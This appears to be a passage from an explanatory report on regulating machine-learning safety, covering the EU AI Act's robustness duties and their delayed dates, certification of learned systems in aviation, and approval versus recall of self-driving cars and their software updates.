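The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. *Article 15* of the Act requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment, and providers may use backup plans to help achieve this. If a system keeps learning after sale, its developers must limit feedback loops like the one between crime forecasts and police patrols. Another article requires providers to monitor how their systems perform in use.

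*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) criticizes Article 15 for setting goals without metrics or thresholds. At the time, the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted was a general overview of ways to assess neural networks. The paper argues that a useful test has to specify which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which changes.

In the road example, a week of rain more than tripled the model's error rate but left its probabilities correct. A provider could choose whichever measure looks better.

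The vagueness is partly deliberate, because no single threshold would suit both a system that grades exams and one that reads X-rays. Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose shared principles with more specific standards for each field.

These duties are not yet in force, so there is no evidence yet on whether they prevent failures. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which according to the National Law Review include those for employment, education and credit assessment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

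Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to driverless cars or aircraft, which the Act leaves mainly to the rules for their own sectors. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same category and requires the Commission to add equivalent safety requirements for AI to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Machine learning in aircraft

Commercial aviation has an unusually strict target, which Hobbs and colleagues give as at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through flight tests alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of non-stop flying by 1,000 aircraft. Manufacturers therefore have to rely on analyzing the design, which is difficult for a large neural network.

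The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a second version of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. It covers systems that assist or work with a person, but not systems that fly without human oversight. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI. A 2026 EU regulation requires several kinds of future aviation rules to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. For unmanned aircraft, the runtime assurance standard ASTM F3269 already gives developers a possible route to certification without verifying every part of the learned controller.

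### Approval before use or recall afterwards

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can require a recall if it later finds a safety defect. Waymo's California permits did not prevent its cars from driving into closed freeway lanes. An approval process can reject a system that fails its tests, but those tests can't provide evidence about conditions too rare to appear in them. Approval also applies to the system and its surroundings as they were when tested, and both can change soon afterward.

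Recalls use evidence from actual driving, but they come only after a system has put people at risk. They also depend on someone noticing the problem. A car's mistake at a closed lane is visible, but when a medical model misses a disease, doctors may not find out until much later, if ever. A regulator can combine the two approaches by first approving a limited area or number of vehicles, then allowing expansion if failure rates in use are low enough.

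The main argument against strict checks on every update is that they delay fixes. Suppose a fault causes 10 dangerous incidents a month and the company has a correction ready. A three-month review would allow 30 more incidents. But the correction could introduce a new fault that causes 100 incidents a month and takes two months to find. If 5% of corrections do this, releasing a correction immediately causes 10 new incidents on average (0.05 × 200), fewer than the 30 allowed by waiting. Above 15%, the review is worth the delay, provided it catches the new faults. The school-bus failures support both sides, since one software update caused them and another was meant to stop them.

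A company can often avoid this choice by suspending operation in the affected conditions, as Waymo did on freeways. During the review, the company loses revenue and its passengers are inconvenienced, but the faulty system isn't driving in those conditions. Suspension is harder to justify for a medical device that patients depend on, so fast approval of corrections matters more for such devices.

The AI Act could also lead companies to postpone useful redesigns of older models to avoid a full assessment. Systems already on sale when the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For systems that keep learning, the Act does allow changes that the provider specified in the original assessment, much like the FDA's plans.

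Runtime assurance can also shorten reviews, because the proof for the monitor and backup remains valid when developers update the learned controller. But it protects only against dangers that engineers designed the monitor to detect. A monitor that prevents collisions would not have kept a car from passing a school bus on an empty road.
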